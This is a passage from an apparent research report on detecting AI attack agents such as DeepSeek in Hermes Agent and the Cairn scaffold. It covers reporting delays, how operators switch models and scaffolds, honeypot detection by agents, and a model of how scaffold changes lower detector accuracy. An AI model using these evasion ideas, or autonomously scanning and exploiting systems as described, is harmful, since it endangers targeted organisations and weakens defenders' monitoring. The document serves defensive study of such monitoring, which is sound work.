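Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, investigated the campaign mentioned earlier, in which a Chinese-speaking operator ran DeepSeek in Hermes Agent. The operator gave the agent a task through Telegram. The agent then searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded published attack code and changed targets when its first attempts failed. It did not break into any of the systems it chose, although the operator had some success with separate manual attacks. The recorded session dates from May 7, and IT Brew dates Unit 42's report to July 30, 84 days later.

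Other cases involve Cairn, an open-source scaffold that attackers have used to break into computers. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), Unit 42 found 25 operations that used a modified version of Cairn against at least 19 organisations. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes another campaign, which Amazon found, against universities in East Asia. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the FBI has warned about another scaffold, ARTEX.

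| Case | Earliest reported activity | Public report or warning | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek in Hermes Agent | May 7 | July 30 | 84 days |
| Modified Cairn, 19 organisations | August | November 12 | 10 to 15 weeks |
| Cairn, universities | September 8 | November 23 (news article) | 76 days |
| ARTEX | August or earlier | November 13 | at least 10 weeks |

These gaps are longer than the time it took to discover the attacks, because investigators also need time to study what they find and warn victims. Some defenders acted earlier. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safety systems had already disabled an account probably linked to the Hermes operator, who had also tried to use OpenAI's models. But a defender who relied on public reports would have waited more than two months in each case.

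Several of these discoveries depended on the operators' mistakes. The exposed logs in the Hermes case came from a file server that the agent itself had started in the wrong folder. Amazon found a Cairn server that anyone could open without a password. In October, the company NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels. Google learned from another exposed server about exploit_agent, a system that turns newly released software fixes into attacks. Investigators learned from these servers which scaffold was running, and often which model, so they didn't need to infer either from behaviour.

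The operators did change models and scaffolds, apparently for practical reasons. The operator in Unit 42's July report had also set up Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and Unit 42 thinks the operator chose DeepSeek in Hermes Agent because it had the fewest restrictions. The operator sent the American tools' traffic through a proxy and changed their privacy settings to make them harder to trace. Another operator used three open-source scaffolds, Cairn, Hermes and Strix, in attacks on at least 27 companies. The group with the modified Cairn kept that scaffold but switched from DeepSeek V4 Flash to the larger V4 Pro for targets that had resisted its first attempts.

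No operator is known to have changed scaffolds to avoid detection. Google's analysts say the attack scaffolds now in use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. The analysts expect attacks to become stealthier as the tools and models improve. They have already seen some attackers try their own scaffolds.

This is weak evidence that no operators change scaffolds to stay hidden. Investigators who find operators through exposed servers mostly find careless ones, and an operator who carefully changes scaffolds is less likely to leave a server exposed.

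However, modifying a scaffold doesn't necessarily hide it. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that Google followed an attacker who was using a customised version of PentAGI, another public scaffold, from late August to early October.

Honeypots could shorten the wait, because they record attacks without depending on an operator's mistake. But agents can learn to avoid them. *Say Shibboleth* cites an attack agent that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included hints and 19% of the time without them. A single change to an agent's instructions could therefore delay the first recording of a new configuration.

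Even a fast detector update may come too late for the first victim. The operations with the modified Cairn lasted between 20 minutes and just over 50 hours. A defender who took one day to enrol a new configuration would miss the shorter ones, although the update could help protect the next target.

### When being faster matters

A simple model shows how much an operator gains by changing scaffolds faster than defenders can respond. Suppose the operator switches to a new scaffold every *S* days, and defenders need *R* days to notice it, collect examples and update the detector. Let *A* be the detector's accuracy on familiar scaffolds and *D* the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on a new one.

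For the first *R* days the accuracy is *A* − *D*, and for the rest of the period it is *A*. If *R* is longer than *S*, the detector never catches up. The average is therefore

average accuracy = *A* − *D* × min(1, *R*/*S*)

where min(1, *R*/*S*) is the smaller of 1 and *R*/*S*, the share of the time that the detector is out of date.

The writing-based detector in *Say Shibboleth* gives one realistic case. On the tool service, its accuracy was 45% in familiar scaffolds and 41% in a new one, so *D* is 4 points. For comparison, imagine a detector that starts at 80% and loses 40 points. If defenders need 14 days to catch up, the averages are:

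| New scaffold every | Drop of 4 points (from 45%) | Drop of 40 points (from 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 44.4% | 73.8% |
| 28 days | 43.0% | 60.0% |
| 14 days or less | 41.0% | 40.0% |

If changing the scaffold lowers a detector's accuracy by 4 points, an operator who always changes it before the detector is updated gains only those 4 points, but a 40-point drop would halve the detector's accuracy. A drop that large is plausible, since the browsing classifiers in *Known By Their Actions* lost about 60 points or more when the scaffold changed.

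The model also shows when defenders should spend money on faster updates. If the operator changes scaffolds every 28 days, cutting the defenders' delay from 14 days to 7 raises the average by 1 point in the first case and 10 in the second. To keep the average loss below 5 points in the second case, defenders would have to either catch up in under 3.5 days or find a kind of evidence that scaffolds affect less, in which case the delay would hardly matter.

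Three and a half days is much shorter than the gaps in the 2026 cases. Enrolment may take only hours, so most of *R* is probably the time before anyone notices the new scaffold. *S* can be very short, because a search like those in *Evo-Bench* takes at most two days and an operator can prepare scaffolds in advance. If every new scaffold caused a large drop, the operator could therefore easily evade detection by switching scaffolds before the detector is updated.

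Operators have often used public scaffolds, which defenders can enrol before an attack. Suppose that three quarters of hostile sessions use enrolled scaffolds and the rest use private ones that defenders never enrol. A 40-point drop on the private scaffolds would then lower the average by only 10 points. Going back to an old private scaffold wouldn't help an operator if defenders had enrolled it in the meantime.

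In the model, every new scaffold reduces the detector's accuracy by the same amount, but in practice some will barely affect the detector and others may defeat it. The model also omits the testing that each new scaffold needs and the possibility that the agent will succeed less often in it. An operator who changes scaffolds every few days to reduce a detector's accuracy by 4 points could easily lose more from failed attacks than they gain from evading detection.

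### Why most alarms can still be false

So far, the model covers only how often a detector correctly identifies hostile agents and leaves out false alarms. As with AlignmentCheck, false alarms can far outnumber correct alarms when most sessions are harmless.

Suppose a cloud company sees a million agent sessions in a month, 100 of them hostile. Its detector flags 95% of the hostile sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so 0.94% of the alarms will be correct.

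Updating the detector for a new scaffold does little about this problem. If a change of scaffold cut the share of hostile sessions that the detector catches from 95% to 55%, the company would find 40 fewer attacks but would still have about 10,000 alarms to check. A fast update would recover those 40 attacks, but it wouldn't make the average alarm much more likely to be right. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless sessions.

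Identifying a popular model has the same limitation as identifying a popular scaffold such as Browser Use, because many legitimate users also use it. *Say Shibboleth* draws its 15 models partly from the most widely used ones on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models, and partly from those that had appeared in real attacks. DeepSeek's models meet both criteria.

Suppose 20,000 of the million sessions, including 60 of the 100 hostile ones, use one popular open-weight model. If a detector recognised this model perfectly, 0.3% of the sessions it flagged would be hostile. That is 30 times the overall rate, but blocking the model would stop 19,940 legitimate sessions along with the 60 hostile ones.

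Knowing which model an agent uses is more useful when combined with other evidence. Assuming the first detector works equally well on every model, a company that checked only the alarms from sessions using this model would have 57 correct alarms and about 199 false ones. About 22% of the alarms would be correct, and a small team could check them all. The company would miss 38 attacks that the first detector had flagged, because those agents used other models. If a new scaffold made the model recognisable in only half of the hostile sessions that use it, the company would find about 28 attacks this way instead of 57.
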